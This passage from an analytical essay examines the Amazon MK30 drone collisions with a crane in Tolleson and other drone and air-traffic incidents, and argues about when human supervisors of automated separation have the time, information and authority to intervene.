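- 05:30: the mobile crane arrives on site
- 06:58: Amazon's ground crew scans the rooftops around the delivery centre and finds no obstruction
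- 07:30 to 08:00: workers erect the crane
- 09:47:24: the drone climbs and leaves the delivery centre
- 09:49:03: its data stop at about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane

The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane reached an estimated 197 feet. Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so the morning scan was nearly three hours old when the drone took off. Scans that far apart could not reliably detect an obstacle that takes half an hour to put up.

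Until 09:49:03 the drone was following its route normally at the planned height. On a map without the crane, the flight would have looked safe until it ended, however closely someone watched. A camera view or a forward-looking sensor might have shown the crane. The official narratives do not describe the remote operator's display or how the drone's obstacle detection performed. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) concluded that either the autonomous systems had failed or the planning had not accounted for the crane.

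The second collision is more troubling. According to NTSB Reports, the second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. It flew the same route, and contact ended at 09:58:08. The crane operator had already felt the first impact and stopped work to investigate, but could not stop the drones.

Seven minutes is far longer than any response time measured in experiments. The records don't show when Amazon's staff noticed the missing drone, what they thought had happened or who could have held the next departure. A lost signal may mean a crash, a broken transmitter or a brief gap in radio coverage, and a company that stopped all flights after every gap might make very few deliveries.

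A narrower rule would avoid most of that drawback. If a drone disappears without explanation, the software could hold later flights on the same route until a person has located the missing drone. The second drone was still on the ground and could have waited safely, so if no one acted, its departure should have been delayed.

Amazon resumed deliveries two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* reports that Amazon's internal review found no fault in the drones or their technology, and that the company added visual inspections for cranes. More inspections would reduce how long a new crane can go unnoticed, but would not by themselves stop a second drone from following the first into an obstacle.

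### Other drone crashes, and who investigates them

No official investigation of a 2026 collision between drones over a city seems to have been published. The most relevant event is a crash early that year, when an MK30 delivery drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Flying magazine reports that AOPA and others cite such failures as an argument against the proposed Part 108 rules, which would rely on automated detection instead of human observation. The argument is sound for an observer who can see the drone's surroundings, but Tolleson suggests that human observation might add very little when a remote coordinator sees only a map.

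Some incidents are never officially investigated. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB declined to investigate after an Amazon drone struck a cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. The damage was minor, so this was a sensible use of investigators' time, but a minor collision may involve the same failure of supervision as a fatal one. Without an official investigation, the company may be the only party that learns the details.

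### No time, too little information, unclear authority

Two earlier MK30 crashes, during tests in Oregon in December 2024, are the clearest case of people having no time to act. DroneXL reports that the sensors misread rain as the ground and the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up. An object dropped from that height lands in about three and a half seconds, less time than the remote pilots in Guendel and colleagues' model needed on average just to notice an alert and form a plan. The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, so a person's last useful chance to intervene was before the update went into service.

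Investigators should distinguish such cases from those in which there was enough time but nobody used it. A good test is to ask when the information needed for a decision first existed anywhere. Faster reactions would have been a poor remedy at Überlingen, where the information was on the controller's radar more than five minutes before the collision, or in Tolleson, where workers had finished erecting the crane almost two hours before the first impact.

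In Washington and in the second Tolleson collision, the warning carried too little information. The tower's alert did not show how urgent the conflict was, and the loss of contact in Tolleson did not show why the drone had disappeared. In both cases, someone had to decide what to do based on a vague signal while other work continued. At Überlingen, by contrast, the TCAS commands were explicit, and a more detailed warning would not have resolved whether to follow them or the controller.

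Unclear authority is easy to recognise at Überlingen because the two orders were opposites, but it was less obvious in Washington. An FAA bulletin from 2022 had warned controllers not to assume that their duty ended once the pilots knew about each other. The controller was still formally required to act, but in practice each approval of visual separation left the conflict to a crew that was looking for the wrong aircraft. Separation software could create the same gap in responsibility if it returns a conflict to a supervisor who assumes the software is still working on a solution.

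### Successful supervision leaves few reports

Accident investigations can't show how often supervision succeeds. The report on a missed conflict might read the same whether controllers caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous conflicts or only half of them. Investigators also know the outcome, so a cue that was one of dozens at the time can look obvious afterwards.

Observations of ordinary work give a rough idea of what accident investigations leave out. Homendy cites a study at two FAA control centres, which counted threats such as blocked radio calls and incorrect readbacks. On average, 15% of threats led to a controller error, and 13% of errors led to a reduced safety margin. Multiplying the two suggests that about 2% of threats led to an error that reduced the margin. This figure can't be used to infer a success rate for supervisors of urban separation software, because it covers conventional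 traffic, where controllers separate aircraft themselves, and because some threats would have been harmless anyway.

The NTSB recommends that the FAA and its partners develop standard measures of how close aircraft come to each other and a process for promptly notifying the people involved. For urban traffic, records of these encounters would be much more useful if they also noted whether a person, the software or luck kept the aircraft apart.
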